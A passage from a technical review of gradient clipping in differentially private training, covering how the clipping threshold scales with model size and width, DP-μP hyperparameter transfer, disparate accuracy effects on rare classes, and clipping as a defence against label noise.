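|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off for the error | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Share of examples clipped | 32% | 62% | 32% |
| Average progress, relative to no clipping | 68% | 38% | 68% |

The larger model uses a quarter of the learning rate and takes four times as many steps. Under the √d rule C doubles, so ηC halves, and the maximum distance one example can move the parameters in a step is half what it was for the smaller model.

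Leaving C at 31.6 slows training less if the researcher also retunes the learning rate. By the speed ratio μ²/ν from Marshall's test, the best possible progress per step is then 79% of what it is without clipping, compared with 90% under the √d rule. A fixed threshold is riskier when a formula sets the learning rate, because the rate isn't raised to compensate for the shorter steps.

The theory assumes that the threshold C scales with √d, and the speed ratio supports this assumption. The ratio depends on the cut-off and the distribution of errors, but not on d. So for the same distribution of errors, the best cut-off is the same at every model size, and the best C is that cut-off times √d.

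### Intrinsic dimension

Real inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, so the number of coordinates can overstate how long they are. Marshall and colleagues therefore use the intrinsic dimension,

Tr(K)/‖K‖

where K is the covariance matrix of the inputs, Tr(K) is their total variance, and ‖K‖ is the variance along the direction in which they vary most. If one coordinate has variance 1 and 999 others have variance 0.01, the intrinsic dimension is about 11. An error of 1 then gives a gradient of norm about 3.3, where 1,000 equal coordinates would give 31.6. Adding another 1,000 coordinates with variance 0.0001 would double the number of parameters and leave the right threshold almost unchanged.

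For neural networks, the team replaced K with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which describes the curvature of the loss when the network is treated as linear around its current parameters. They trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a squared-error loss. The intrinsic dimension of ResNet-18 rose from about 100 to about 1,000 during training, while that of a small vision transformer, ViT-S/16, stayed near 300. Both networks have millions of parameters, so a rule based on √(number of parameters) could give a badly wrong threshold. If the largest curvature had stayed the same, the growth in ResNet-18's intrinsic dimension would have required a threshold about three times as high by the end of training.

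These measurements suggest that architecture matters when choosing C. In runs without clipping, Marshall and colleagues estimated how three thresholds would have affected the mini-batch gradients. The largest, 10, would rarely have shortened a gradient. Smaller thresholds passed the speed test on ResNet-18 but not on the vision transformer. Because the measurements cover only one size of each architecture, they don't show how C should change as a given network gets wider.

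### A threshold that follows the loss

Gradients also shrink as the errors do. With R for the excess loss and V for the variance of the label noise, the schedule that Marshall and colleagues proposed is

C = κ·√(d·(2R + V))

where 2R + V is the mean squared error and κ is a constant to tune. If κ is below 1, they multiply the learning rate by 1/κ to make up for the progress that clipping removes. The schedule works because μ and ν both depend mainly on the ratio of the cut-off to the root-mean-square error, and a fixed κ keeps that ratio fixed.

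| Mean squared error | C when d = 1,000 | C when d = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63 | 126 |
| 1 | 32 | 63 |

With κ = 1, as in this table, a fourfold increase in d cancels a fourfold fall in the mean squared error. The quantity d(2R + V) is also the mean squared norm of the per-example gradients, so the schedule keeps C at a fixed multiple of the root-mean-square gradient norm. Software that already computes the norms can apply the schedule without knowing d. For heavy-tailed gradients, a quantile of the norms is safer because a few very large norms can inflate the root-mean-square.

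Label noise stops the threshold from falling to zero. In the earlier example where 10% of the labels are wrong by 10, the root-mean-square error falls only from 3.32 to 3.16 while the model's own error falls from 1 to 0.1. The threshold barely changes, so the effect of clipping depends on κ. At κ = 0.1, the speed ratio rises from about 6.5 to over 400 over that period. At κ = 3, the cut-off ends up just below the errors on the wrong labels, and clipping slows training by about 10%. Marshall and colleagues left a thorough test of the schedule to future work.

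### Keeping updates comparable across widths

Widening a deep network changes the gradients of its layers in different ways. Maximal update parametrisation (μP), which Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced in 2020, is a set of rules for the initial weights and learning rates that keeps training comparable across widths. (Its μ is unrelated to Marshall's factor.) This lets a researcher find the best learning rate on a narrow network and use it on a wide one.

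Consider a layer with n_in inputs and n_out outputs. μP keeps a typical activation at a size of about 1, whatever the width, and does the same for the change that a training step makes to it. The layer's input then has length about √n_in and its output about √n_out. The weights, and each update to them, must therefore stretch a vector by a factor of order √(n_out/n_in). The most that a matrix can stretch any vector is its spectral norm, so the learning rate for the layer should be proportional to

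√(n_out/n_in) / (spectral norm of the update before scaling by the learning rate)

Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, use this rule as the starting point for private training. They also estimate the norm of a per-example gradient under μP. Each output has an effect of order 1/n_out on the loss, so the backpropagated error has norm about 1/√n_out. Multiplying this by the norm of the activation, about √n_in, gives a gradient norm of order √(n_in/n_out) for the layer.

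If the width rises from 320 to 1,280, the gradient norm halves in the input layer, stays the same in the hidden layers and doubles in the output layer. The output layer is effectively a regression on the activations of the last hidden layer, so the √d rule applies there too.

This implies that a threshold on the whole gradient should grow more slowly than √n until the output layer dominates. Suppose 20 hidden layers each have gradient norm 1, the output layer has norm 2, and the input layer is negligible. The total norm is 4.9, and quadrupling the width raises it to 6, an increase of 22%. This inference relies on the estimated norms and assumes the loss stays fixed, but wider networks usually fit their data better, which makes their gradients smaller.

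### A width rule for clipped updates

*Tensor Programs IVb* (Yang and Littwin, 2023) gives an explicit rule for how thresholds should grow with width, but the rule applies to updates rather than per-example gradients. The optimiser first turns the batch gradient into an update for each layer, and clipping then limits the norm of that update. In any reasonable parametrisation, the entries of the update are about 1 in size before scaling by the learning rate, so its norm is about the square root of the number of entries.

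| Parameters | Number of entries | Threshold grows as | Factor from width 320 to 1,280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden weights | n × n | n | 4 |
| Input and output weights | n × a constant | √n | 2 |
| Single numbers | 1 | Constant | 1 |

In a wide enough network, a threshold that grows more slowly than this clips every update, and one that grows faster clips none. The learning rates must change too, since clipping shortens the updates. The paper's printed formula divides an update by the smaller of its norm and the threshold, which would leave long updates uncapped. Dividing by the larger caps them and doesn't change the scaling argument.

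Using this rule for C would be a mistake. Under μP, one example's hidden-layer gradient doesn't grow with width, so a cap four times as high would let through gradients that the smaller model's cap clipped.

Yang and Littwin set aside clipping the whole batch gradient before it reaches the optimiser. They call this meaningless for Adam, because Adam rescales gradients anyway. That claim is too strong even for batch clipping, since Adam averages over many steps and a cap still reduces the weight of one extreme batch. The claim doesn't apply to per-example clipping, because Adam can't undo a change in the relative weights of the examples.

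### Normalised gradients need a different learning rate

DP-μP, a method from Wang and colleagues, removes the threshold C. It scales every example's gradient in each layer to a fixed length, so only the length for each layer has to be chosen. They scale each layer separately because μP defines its rules layer by layer.

Normalisation changes the learning-rate rule for plain stochastic gradient descent. With ordinary gradients, the average gradient has a spectral norm of order √(n_in/n_out). Dividing the target spectral norm of the update, √(n_out/n_in), by this gives a learning rate proportional to n_out/n_in. After normalisation, the average's spectral norm doesn't depend on width, so the learning rate is proportional to √(n_out/n_in).

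| Optimiser | Ordinary gradients | Normalised gradients, no noise | Normalised gradients, mostly noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | n_out/n_in | √(n_out/n_in) | √(n_out/n_in) / ((σ/B)(√n_in + √n_out)) |
| Adam | 1/n_in | 1/n_in | √(n_out/n_in) / (√n_in + √n_out) |
| Muon | √(n_out/n_in) | √(n_out/n_in) | √(n_out/n_in) |

Adam and Muon already discard the overall scale of the gradient, so normalisation does not change their scaling rules. Muon also makes each update stretch vectors about equally in every direction, which fixes the update's spectral norm even when the update is mostly noise.

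In hidden layers with equal numbers of inputs and outputs, n_out/n_in and its square root are both 1, so it makes no difference which one scales the learning rate. The choice does matter in the input and output layers. When the width grows from 320 to 1,280, the input layer's learning rate rises fourfold with ordinary gradients and twofold with normalised ones, and the output layer's falls by the same factors. With these rules and no noise, the training curves of a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 lined up across widths.

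### Why privacy noise breaks the transfer

Privacy noise grows with width even when the gradients do not. The noise in a layer is a matrix of independent Gaussian values with standard deviation σ/B, where σ is the noise multiplier and B the batch size. Its spectral norm is about

(σ/B)(√n_in + √n_out)

In a hidden layer, quadrupling the width doubles this norm.

If the noise is much larger than the average gradient, the noise determines the size of the update. The μP rule then halves the learning rate to keep the noisy update at the same size, which also halves the useful part. Doubling the learning rate would restore the useful part but also double the noise. When Wang and colleagues relied on this rule alone, the curves for different widths separated.

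Their solution is to make the small model's tuning runs as noisy as the large model's training. For hidden layers of width 320 and 1,280, the noise norms differ by a factor of 2√1,280/(2√320) = 2, so the small model needs twice the noise multiplier σ. If the privacy target for the large model requires σ = 1, the tuning runs on the small one use σ = 2.

The noise norm depends on σ and B only through their ratio, so the same reasoning covers batch size. The team scaled σ in proportion to B, kept the number of steps fixed, and found that the training curves for different batch sizes matched. Scaling σ this way leaves the privacy guarantee roughly unchanged, because a larger batch also raises each example's chance of selection.

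### Dividing the clipping budget among layers

As the hidden layers widen, the input and output dimensions of the task stay fixed, so the noise grows less in the first and last layers than in the hidden ones. A single noise multiplier therefore can't match every layer. Wang and colleagues correct for this by giving the layers different caps.

Let layer l keep a gradient of length 1/√D_l, with the shares 1/D_l adding up to 1. The whole gradient of an example then always has length 1, so the sensitivity stays the same however the layers divide the budget. The ratio of noise to gradient in a layer is proportional to

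(σ√D_l/B)(√n_in + √n_out)

The small model divides its budget equally among its layers. Each layer's ratio must be the same at both widths, which determines the small model's noise multiplier and how the large model divides its budget.

Take a five-layer network for CIFAR-10, with 3,072 inputs, 10 outputs and hidden layers that grow from 320 to 1,280.

| Layer | Growth in the noise norm | Share at width 320 | Share at width 1,280 |
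|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1.24 | 20% | 9% |
| Each of three hidden layers | 2.00 | 20% | 24% |
| Output | 1.85 | 20% | 20% |

The small model needs 1.84 times the noise multiplier of the large one, slightly less than the factor of 2 for hidden layers alone. In the large model, some of the budget shifts from the input layer, where the noise has grown least, to the hidden layers. In a more extreme example from Wang and colleagues, where width grows from 128 to 8,192, the small model needs a noise multiplier of 6.9 if the large one uses 1, and the input layer's share of the budget falls to 2%.

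The scale parameters of normalisation layers follow a different formula. Each one multiplies a single activation, so the spectral norm of their noise is the size of the largest entry, which grows only as √(ln n). It increases by 11% from width 320 to 1,280.

In practice, the privacy accountant first gives the noise multiplier for the large model. The equations then give the small model's noise multiplier and the large model's caps. A search on the small model finds the best learning rate, which the μP rule converts into a rate for each layer of the large model. In the case with width 8,192, a learning rate of 1 on the small model becomes 25 for the input layer, 0.86 for the hidden layers and 0.13 for the output layer.

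### How well the learning rate transferred

The clearest test used the five-layer network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, with widths from 256 to 8,192. For each width, the team searched for the learning rate that gave the best test accuracy, averaging over five seeds. "Standard" below means training without the μP rules.

| Method | Best rate at width 8,192, relative to width 256 | Test accuracy at width 8,192 |
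|---|---|---|
| SGD, standard | 0.18 | 41.2% |
| SGD, DP-μP | 1.57 | 41.8% |
| Adam, standard | 0.20 | 41.1% |
| Adam, DP-μP | 1.80 | 41.8% |
| Muon, DP-μP | 0.76 | 40.8% |

Without μP, the best learning rate fell roughly as one over the square root of the width, so a rate tuned at width 256 would have been more than five times too high at width 8,192. With DP-μP, it would have been too low for SGD and Adam and too high for Muon, but always by less than a factor of two, which is about the spacing between the rates tested in many searches. The reported accuracies come from rates tuned at width 8,192, so they don't show how much accuracy would be lost by transferring a rate from a smaller model. DP-μP's advantage of 0.6 points over standard training is small, and its main benefit is that the search takes less compute.

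For a vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate changed by only about 15% between widths 192 and 960 with each of the three optimisers. These were weak models, with accuracy between 30% and 37%. Wang and colleagues also report that wider transformers reached a lower training loss on CIFAR-100, but that comparison favours the wide models because the narrow ones train with extra noise by design.

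The largest test used character-level GPT-2 models trained on the text of Shakespeare, with widths of 320, 640 and 1,280 (76 million, 227 million and 788 million parameters). The learning rates ranked in the same order at all three widths. Tuning on the smallest model cut the theoretical computation for the search by 90% and shortened each run from about 30 minutes to 11. The evidence consists of training-loss curves on a very small data set, so it is a weak guide to private pretraining on realistic text.

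The theory assumes that gradients within a batch are aligned well enough for their average to keep a steady fraction of their length, and that noise dominates the update. These assumptions are in tension. In the case with width 8,192, σ = 1 and batches of 500, the noise in a hidden layer has a spectral norm of about 0.36. Perfectly aligned gradients would average to a norm of 0.52, so the noise dominates only if the gradients largely cancel.

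Wang and colleagues support the alignment assumption with measurements of the noisy average, whose norm halved each time the batch size doubled. Noise shrinks this way, but the average of well-aligned gradients would have kept its length. The method can work with poor alignment if it is equally poor at both widths, but these measurements are too dominated by noise to test that.

DP-μP also doesn't cover depth. All layers share one clipping threshold, so going from 12 to 48 layers halves the length that each layer's gradient may keep, while the noise in each layer stays the same. The DP-μP paper expects the noise that accumulates over many layers to violate the matching condition, and leaves open whether any rule for depth can exist. Its ε of 2 covers only the final training run, so the hyperparameter search must either use public data or count towards the privacy loss. With extremely large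 batches, as in VaultGemma, noise no longer dominates, and the rules for normalised gradients without noise apply instead.

### Longer gradients and more noise

When the threshold C has a scale, as in ordinary DP-SGD, increasing model size has opposing effects on the best C. Training more parameters usually makes gradients longer, which favours a higher C. It also adds coordinates to the noise, whose total length grows as the square root of the number of trained parameters, which favours a lower C.

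Rehn and colleagues' formula for minimising the error of the noisy sum shows that either effect can be stronger. The table uses the earlier example of 100 long gradients that all point the same way.

| Trained parameters | Norm of the long gradients | Best C at σ = 1 | Best C at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| 40,000 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| 40,000 | 20 | 4 | 10 |

If the norm doubles when the number of parameters quadruples, as the √d rule implies, the best threshold falls slightly under strong noise and rises under weak noise, so no single power of model size fits both cases. The formula holds the learning rate fixed, and retuning the rate would remove part of the difference.

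When Rehn and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters on SUN397, the longer gradients had the stronger effect, and large thresholds worked best on both an easy task and a hard one. Most gradients had norms above 42, the highest threshold they had used on this data set when training few parameters. Even the hardest classes kept most of their gradient at the lowest useful threshold.

Rehn and colleagues suggest that this happened because full fine-tuning trained 50 to 200 times as many parameters. If every parameter contributed equally to the squared norm, gradients would be 7 to 14 times as long. The hard task would have benefited from an even higher threshold, but the added noise began to outweigh the gain.

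In another experiment, the same team fine-tuned ViT-Tiny with LoRA adapters, holding C at 1 and tuning the learning rate and batch size. Raising the rank of the adapters from 1 to 16, which gives them 16 times as many parameters, lowered accuracy from 41.1% to 38.0% at ε = 0.5, but only from 65.1% to 64.8% at ε = 8. The added noise from the extra parameters would explain this pattern, although a threshold of 1 may also have suited the larger adapters less well.

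The size of the pretrained model can have the opposite effect to the number of trained parameters. When few parameters were trained, Rehn's ViT-Base did best with a lower threshold than the much smaller ViT-Tiny, probably because it already fit more of the examples well and so had shorter gradients. At least three factors related to model size therefore affect the best C: the number of trained parameters, the width of the layers, and how well the model already fits the data. None of these experiments varied width alone while also tuning C.

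### Why a constant threshold is common

Many researchers use the same threshold for every model. Rehn and colleagues list five papers from 2022 to 2024 that set the threshold C to 1 throughout, and an earlier one that used 0.1. Private training is slow, so researchers often tune only the learning rate.

The same threshold can work across model sizes because it is usually set very low. If nearly every gradient is longer than 1 at every size, clipping at 1 normalises nearly all of them to the same length, and the exact threshold hardly matters. McKenna's BERT models all trained close to full normalisation, and the largest was more than 100 times the size of the smallest. Their results show that near-normalisation works over that range, but not that 1 is the best threshold for each model.

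Normalisation gives hard examples less weight, which lowered accuracy by up to about three points under strong privacy in Rehn's comparison. A constant cap in the middle of the range of gradient norms can instead affect small and large models differently. A cap of 10 leaves gradients unchanged in a small model where their norms are between 1 and 8, but shortens most gradients in a large model where they run from 5 to 40. The large model is then close to normalised training, for which the SGD learning rate should grow as √(n_out/n_in), while the small model still follows n_out/n_in. Neither rule would reliably transfer a learning rate between the two models.

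## What the cap does to hard and rare examples

Suppose an image classifier assigns a probability of 1% to the labels of two training photographs. One is a common dog breed with the wrong label, and the other is a rare breed, correctly labeled, that the model hasn't learned yet. With cross-entropy, both examples have an error of 0.99 (one minus the probability), so their gradients can be equally long. If they are, the cap shortens both by the same factor, because it depends only on length. This reduces the influence of the wrong label, but it also slows the model's learning of the rare breed.

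### Retained weight

Rehn and colleagues measure how hard the cap falls on a class by its retained weight, which is the average over the class's examples of

min(1, C/‖g_i‖)

A retained weight of 1 means the cap leaves every gradient in the class unchanged. For example, an easy class might have gradients of norm 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2, and a hard class might have gradients of norm 5, 10, 10 and 20.

| Threshold | Retained weight, easy class | Retained weight, hard class | Total length, easy class | Total length, hard class |
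|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.88 | 4 | 35 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 4 | 45 |

At C = 1, a hard example still pulls at least as much as an easy one despite its low retained weight, because its clipped gradient has length 1, the most that the cap allows. But the hard class's total pull falls from 11 times the easy class's to 1.3 times. A hard class that is also rare depends on its extra pull to balance the common classes, much as the single 3 did in the data 0, 0 and 3.

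### Hard classes in scene recognition

Rehn and colleagues calculated retained weights for private fine-tuning on SUN397, a dataset of scene photographs, and ordered its 397 classes by accuracy. At small thresholds, the retained weight dropped steeply towards the hardest classes. Larger thresholds flattened the curve and raised accuracy on those classes, but slightly lowered it on easy ones. The differences between thresholds grew as the task became harder.

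The cost to easy classes probably comes from the privacy noise, which grows with C while their short gradients stay the same.

Classes with low accuracy tend to have long gradients, so the slope in retained weight is unsurprising. Those curves also come from a single random seed. The changes in accuracy are better evidence. Rehn and colleagues found similar patterns with LoRA, in text classification, and in a small network trained from scratch, but not with full fine-tuning, where the thresholds were much higher. All of these runs included privacy noise, so we can't isolate the cap's effect from them.

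### Small data sets in a mixture

Wang's SuperGLUE experiment used micro-batch clipping without privacy noise. Clipping helped the largest task, ReCoRD, and hurt most of the smaller ones. ReCoRD supplied about 101,000 of the roughly 125,000 training examples, and the other seven tasks had between 250 and 9,427 each.

Wang suspects that the cap suppressed the smaller tasks' gradients as if they were obstacles to training. The ReCoRD scores fit this explanation. Without clipping, accuracy on ReCoRD was 84.5% when the model trained on it alone but 83.9% when it trained on the mixture. Clipping recovered 0.4 of the 0.6 points lost.

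The evidence is thin, however. Wang reports no repeated runs, and some of the smaller tasks have tiny validation sets. COPA's has 100 questions, so one answer changes its accuracy by a percentage point. The method also capped the average gradient of each group of 16 examples. If batches drew on the tasks in proportion to their size, a typical group contained about 13 ReCoRD examples, and the cap could not have limited the other three separately.

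### Unequal accuracy under DP-SGD

Concern about rare groups began with private training. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) showed that DP-SGD lowers accuracy more for groups with little training data. The effect appeared in both a gender classifier trained on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, and a sentiment classifier trained on 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English.

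To separate the causes, one experiment cut the number of handwritten 8s in MNIST from 5,851 to 500 and trained a small network with and without each part of DP-SGD.

| Training | Accuracy on 8s | Norm of the average gradient for 8s |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping, no noise | 97% | From 12 to below 1 |
| Clipping only | 93% | From 116 to below 20 |
| Noise only | 93% | High at first, then fell quickly |
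| Clipping and noise | 77% | From 170 to 110 |

Clipping and noise each lowered accuracy on 8s by 4 percentage points alone, but by 20 together. Accuracy on 2s, a well-represented class, fell only from 99% to 98%. A batch of 256 contained two or three 8s. After clipping at C = 1, their gradients could add up to a length of at most 2 or 3, while the noise had a standard deviation of 0.8 in every direction. Without the cap, the 8s' gradients were long enough to overcome that noise.

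In *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026), Zhang, Xie and colleagues prove that DP-SGD has a much larger test error on rare kinds of examples than on the data as a whole. They attribute this to the combined effect of clipping and noise. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives error bounds that trace unequal performance to clipping, data imbalance, and differences in how strong each group's features are.

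### Changed direction or shorter steps

Clipping shortens the batch gradient and changes its direction. In *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, Esipova, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2022) argue that the change in direction causes most of the harm to rare groups, because a higher learning rate can make up for a shorter step but not for a wrong direction.

The earlier batch with three gradients of (1, 0) and one of (0, 10) illustrates the argument. For a small step, an example's loss drops by the learning rate times the inner product of its gradient with the update. The table gives those inner products for C = 1.

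| Update | Each common example | The rare example |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 0.75 | 25 |
| Per-example clipping | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| Clipped direction, original length | 2.5 | 8.3 |
| Original direction, clipped length | 0.23 | 7.6 |

Clipping leaves progress on the common examples unchanged and cuts progress on the rare one to a tenth. If the update keeps its original direction, raising the learning rate 3.3 times restores both values in the first row. No learning rate can restore both with the clipped direction, because changing the learning rate scales progress on the common and rare examples by the same factor.

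Esipova and colleagues ran this comparison on MNIST with few 8s and no privacy noise. Steps with the original direction and the clipped length gave 93.5% accuracy on 8s and 99.0% on 2s. Steps with the clipped direction and the original length gave 84.1% on 8s and 96.8% on 2s. The misdirected steps were probably also longer, in which case the comparison slightly overstates the effect of direction.

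They also argue that noise matters less, since it has no systematic direction and tends to cancel over many steps. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's results suggest this is only partly right. Noise alone did little damage to the 8s, but it made the damage from clipping much worse.

### Rescaling gradients and raising thresholds

The remedy that Esipova and colleagues propose is to shrink all gradients by the same factor, C/Z, where Z is an adaptive estimate of the largest gradient norm. Gradients longer than Z get length C, so the privacy guarantee still holds. Each gradient therefore becomes

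min(C/Z, C/‖g_i‖)·g_i = (C/Z)·min(1, Z/‖g_i‖)·g_i

The right-hand side is ordinary per-example clipping at threshold Z, multiplied by C/Z. The noise, σC, is also C/Z times what threshold Z would require. Rescaling all gradients together is therefore the same as using DP-SGD with a high, adaptive threshold and a lower learning rate.

*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) proposed an alternative, giving each group its own threshold. Esipova and colleagues compared the two remedies on MNIST, with 8s making up about 1% of the data, and on CelebA, where the model classified faces by gender and did worse on people wearing glasses.

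| Method | MNIST, 2s | MNIST, 8s | CelebA, no glasses | CelebA, glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 98.0% | 84.3% | 95.8% | 89.7% |
| DP-SGD, C = 1 | 89.0% | 26.3% | 86.5% | 74.0% |
| Group thresholds | 89.5% | 59.3% | 91.8% | 79.7% |
| Rescaling | 92.0% | 65.5% | 94.2% | 84.5% |

Both remedies helped the rare groups greatly without hurting the common ones. But group thresholds require developers to know which group each training example belongs to, and collecting that information can put people's privacy at risk.

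The gains from rescaling look less reliable in a broader test. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, note that Esipova's team used one fixed group of settings and did not tune them separately. Demelius's team trained models on six data sets, four of records about people and two of images, over a wide range of learning rates, batch sizes and other settings. Rescaling narrowed the accuracy gap between groups on only two of the six, whether or not they tuned each method, though it seldom made results worse.

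The same study tested a claim by de Oliveira and colleagues (2023) that DP-SGD doesn't have to be unfair if developers tune its settings for private training instead of borrowing them from ordinary training. Before tuning, DP-SGD widened the accuracy gap on four of the six data sets. Tuning for overall performance narrowed the gap on three, but eliminated the harm from DP-SGD on only one. Tuning only the clipping threshold did not reliably help. However, the study tested thresholds of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, so this result is weak evidence about the much higher thresholds that helped hard classes in Rehn's experiments.

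Whether DP-SGD widens the gap between groups also depends on the measure. On Adult, a data set for predicting income, it widened the gap between men and women in accuracy but not in AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

### When an adaptive threshold falls too far

A threshold that follows typical gradient norms can make the problem worse. As a model learns the easy examples, their gradients shrink and lower the threshold, so the cap removes more of the gradients from examples the model hasn't learned yet. Zhao, Rehn and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping*. Without adding privacy noise, they estimate the mean of data in which 60% of the points are near 0 and 40% are near 1.

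With a threshold that tracks the median gradient norm, the estimate goes to 0 instead of the correct 0.4. The threshold falls to the length of the majority's gradients, so after clipping all gradients have the same length and the majority outweighs the minority by 60 to 40. This moves the estimate towards 0, which shortens the majority's gradients and lowers the threshold again.

Zhao and colleagues prevent the collapse by setting a minimum for the threshold. In this example, the minimum would have to be at least 0.6 to give an estimate of 0.4, since a minimum of 0.3 would leave the estimate at 0.2.

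They then trained a ResNet-18 privately on Fashion-MNIST. Its ten classes have the same number of pictures, so they differ in difficulty but not in rarity. The averages below cover ten runs.

| Method | Mean of classes, ε = 1 | Worst class, ε = 1 | Mean of classes, ε = 4 | Worst class, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive with a minimum | 77.1% | 26.2% | 82.3% | 42.1% |
| Constant threshold | 76.4% | 17.3% | 81.6% | 36.1% |
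| Adaptive without a minimum | 75.9% | 11.5% | 80.0% | 32.7% |
| Automatic clipping | 74.7% | 8.0% | 80.1% | 27.4% |

At ε = 1, mean accuracy differed by less than 3 points while worst-class accuracy differed by 18, so overall accuracy can hide most of the harm. The advantage over a constant threshold is less certain, because worst-class accuracy was nearly the same for both methods at ε = 2 (39.4% and 38.8%) and varied a good deal between runs.

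### Longer training, better features and other optimisers

Longer training does not seem to solve the problem with differential privacy. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that more passes through the data used up the privacy budget without closing the gap for 8s. More steps also require more noise and do not remove the clipping bias.

Better pretrained features address the cause more directly, because a model that already recognises the hard cases produces smaller gradients on them. With LoRA, Rehn's stronger model at ε = 8 had stable accuracy across classes at every threshold tested, while the weaker model at ε = 1 lost accuracy on its hardest classes when the threshold was small. The two runs also differed in privacy level, so better features may explain only part of this result. Pretraining was not enough in the 2019 face experiments, which started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet.

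For classes that are rare but not unusually hard, the choice of optimiser can matter as much as the cap. Tang, Zhiyanov and Lécuyer (2025), in *On the Performance of Differentially Private Optimization with Heavy-Tail Class Imbalance*, explain that gradients from one class tend to point the same way, so their sum still grows in proportion to the class's size after clipping. With a cap of C = 1, a class of 1,024 examples can contribute a vector of length 1,024, while a class of 8 can contribute only a vector of length 8.

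Adam normally offsets this by taking relatively larger steps for parameters with small gradients. Privacy noise hides which gradients are small, so Tang and colleagues used a version of Adam that subtracts the known variance of the noise. They tested it on synthetic data with a linear model and a threshold that clipped every gradient. Training accuracy on the 128 rarest classes, which had 8 examples each, was 9.5%, about 8 points higher than with ordinary private Adam, but accuracy on the most common class fell from 93.0% to 87.5%. Both runs used the same clipping, so the difference came entirely from how the optimiser handled the noise.

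## Use against mislabelled, poisoned and memorised data

Wrong labels, examples planted by an attacker and secrets repeated in training text can all produce large gradients at some stage of training, so capping each example's gradient norm looks like a simple defence. Researchers have tried clipping against all three, often without the noise that private training adds. It works best when the harmful examples are few and their gradients point in different directions.

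### Wrong labels and a linear classifier

Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?*, proved that clipping alone does not protect even a linear classifier from random label errors. They studied two-class problems in which every label is equally likely to be flipped, and assumed one example per step, so per-example and batch clipping are the same. Clipped training of a linear model then minimises a Huber-style loss, which is still convex and grows without limit on a mislabelled example. Philip Long and Rocco Servedio had shown in 2010 that for any loss of this kind there is a data set that a straight line separates perfectly, but on which the linear model with the lowest loss on the noisy labels does no better than guessing.

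Menon and colleagues use a data set of six points in three opposite pairs. A quarter of the data lies at ±(1, 0), a quarter at ±(1/24, 5/24) and half at ±(1/24, −1/24). The correct label is the sign of the first coordinate, so the parameters θ = (1, 0) classify every point correctly.

When 10% of the labels are flipped, the mislabelled copies of ±(1, 0) keep the first parameter, θ₁, from growing much, because a larger θ₁ raises the loss on them. The other four points are so close to the origin that their predicted probabilities stay near 1/2 unless the model's parameters are large. The easiest way to make these predictions more confident is to raise θ₂, which has a strong effect on ±(1/24, 5/24). But once θ₂ exceeds θ₁, the model misclassifies ±(1/24, −1/24), which make up half the data.

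The proof caps the slope of the loss, which is equivalent to capping the gradient's norm only if all inputs have the same length. The inputs here have different lengths, which changes the outcome.

| Training with 10% of labels flipped | θ₁ | θ₂ | Points classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 2.8 | 4.3 | 50% |
| C = 0.3 | 13.2 | 3.4 | 100% |
| C = 0.3, every input extended to length 1 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 50% |

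In the second row, the cap shortens only gradients from ±(1, 0), the longest inputs. This weakens their mislabelled copies enough for θ₁ to outgrow θ₂. In the third row, each point has an extra coordinate of random sign that brings its length to 1 but carries no information about the label. The cap now affects all the points alike, and the failure returns. Menon's negative result therefore applies to per-example clipping, though not on the original data set.

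In another test, Menon and colleagues added 50 outliers, with input vectors about 200 times as long as usual, to 10,000 ordinary points. Capping the slope of the loss did not help, because each outlier's gradient could still be about 200 times as large as an ordinary point's. Capping each example's gradient norm at C would have limited the norm of the outliers' combined gradient to 50C.

They also trained classifiers on noisy samples around the six points, with 45% of the labels flipped, and found that the capped loss did as badly as the ordinary one. But they set the cap on the slope at 1, and the slope of the logistic loss is always below 1. The two losses were therefore identical, and the comparison did not test the effect of clipping.

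### A loss that discounts hopeless examples

Menon and colleagues' alternative is a partially Huberised loss, which caps one factor of the gradient instead of the whole. If p is the probability that the model gives to the labelled class, cross-entropy is −log p, and its slope with respect to p is −1/p. Limiting the size of that slope to τ gives

−log p when p is above 1/τ

1 + log τ − τp when p is at or below 1/τ

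The table shows how hard an example then pulls on the model's score in a problem with two classes.

| Probability of the labelled class | Cross-entropy | Slope capped at 0.5 | Partially Huberised, τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

An ordinary cap stops a mislabelled example's pull on the model from growing as the model becomes surer that the label is wrong, whereas the partially Huberised loss shrinks that pull towards zero. It also limits the loss on any one example to 1 + log τ, or 3.3 when τ = 10. Menon and colleagues used this limit to prove that the best model for the clean labels has a loss on the noisy labels within a fixed amount of the lowest possible.

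However, the loss discounts rare examples as heavily as mislabelled ones. In the earlier example of two dog photographs whose labels each had a probability of 1%, both would lose about nine-tenths of their influence on the model, whereas a cap of 0.5 would halve it. At the extreme of τ = 1, the loss is linear in p and can be very hard to train on. A ResNet-50 trained with that setting reached only 12% accuracy on CIFAR-100, even with clean labels.

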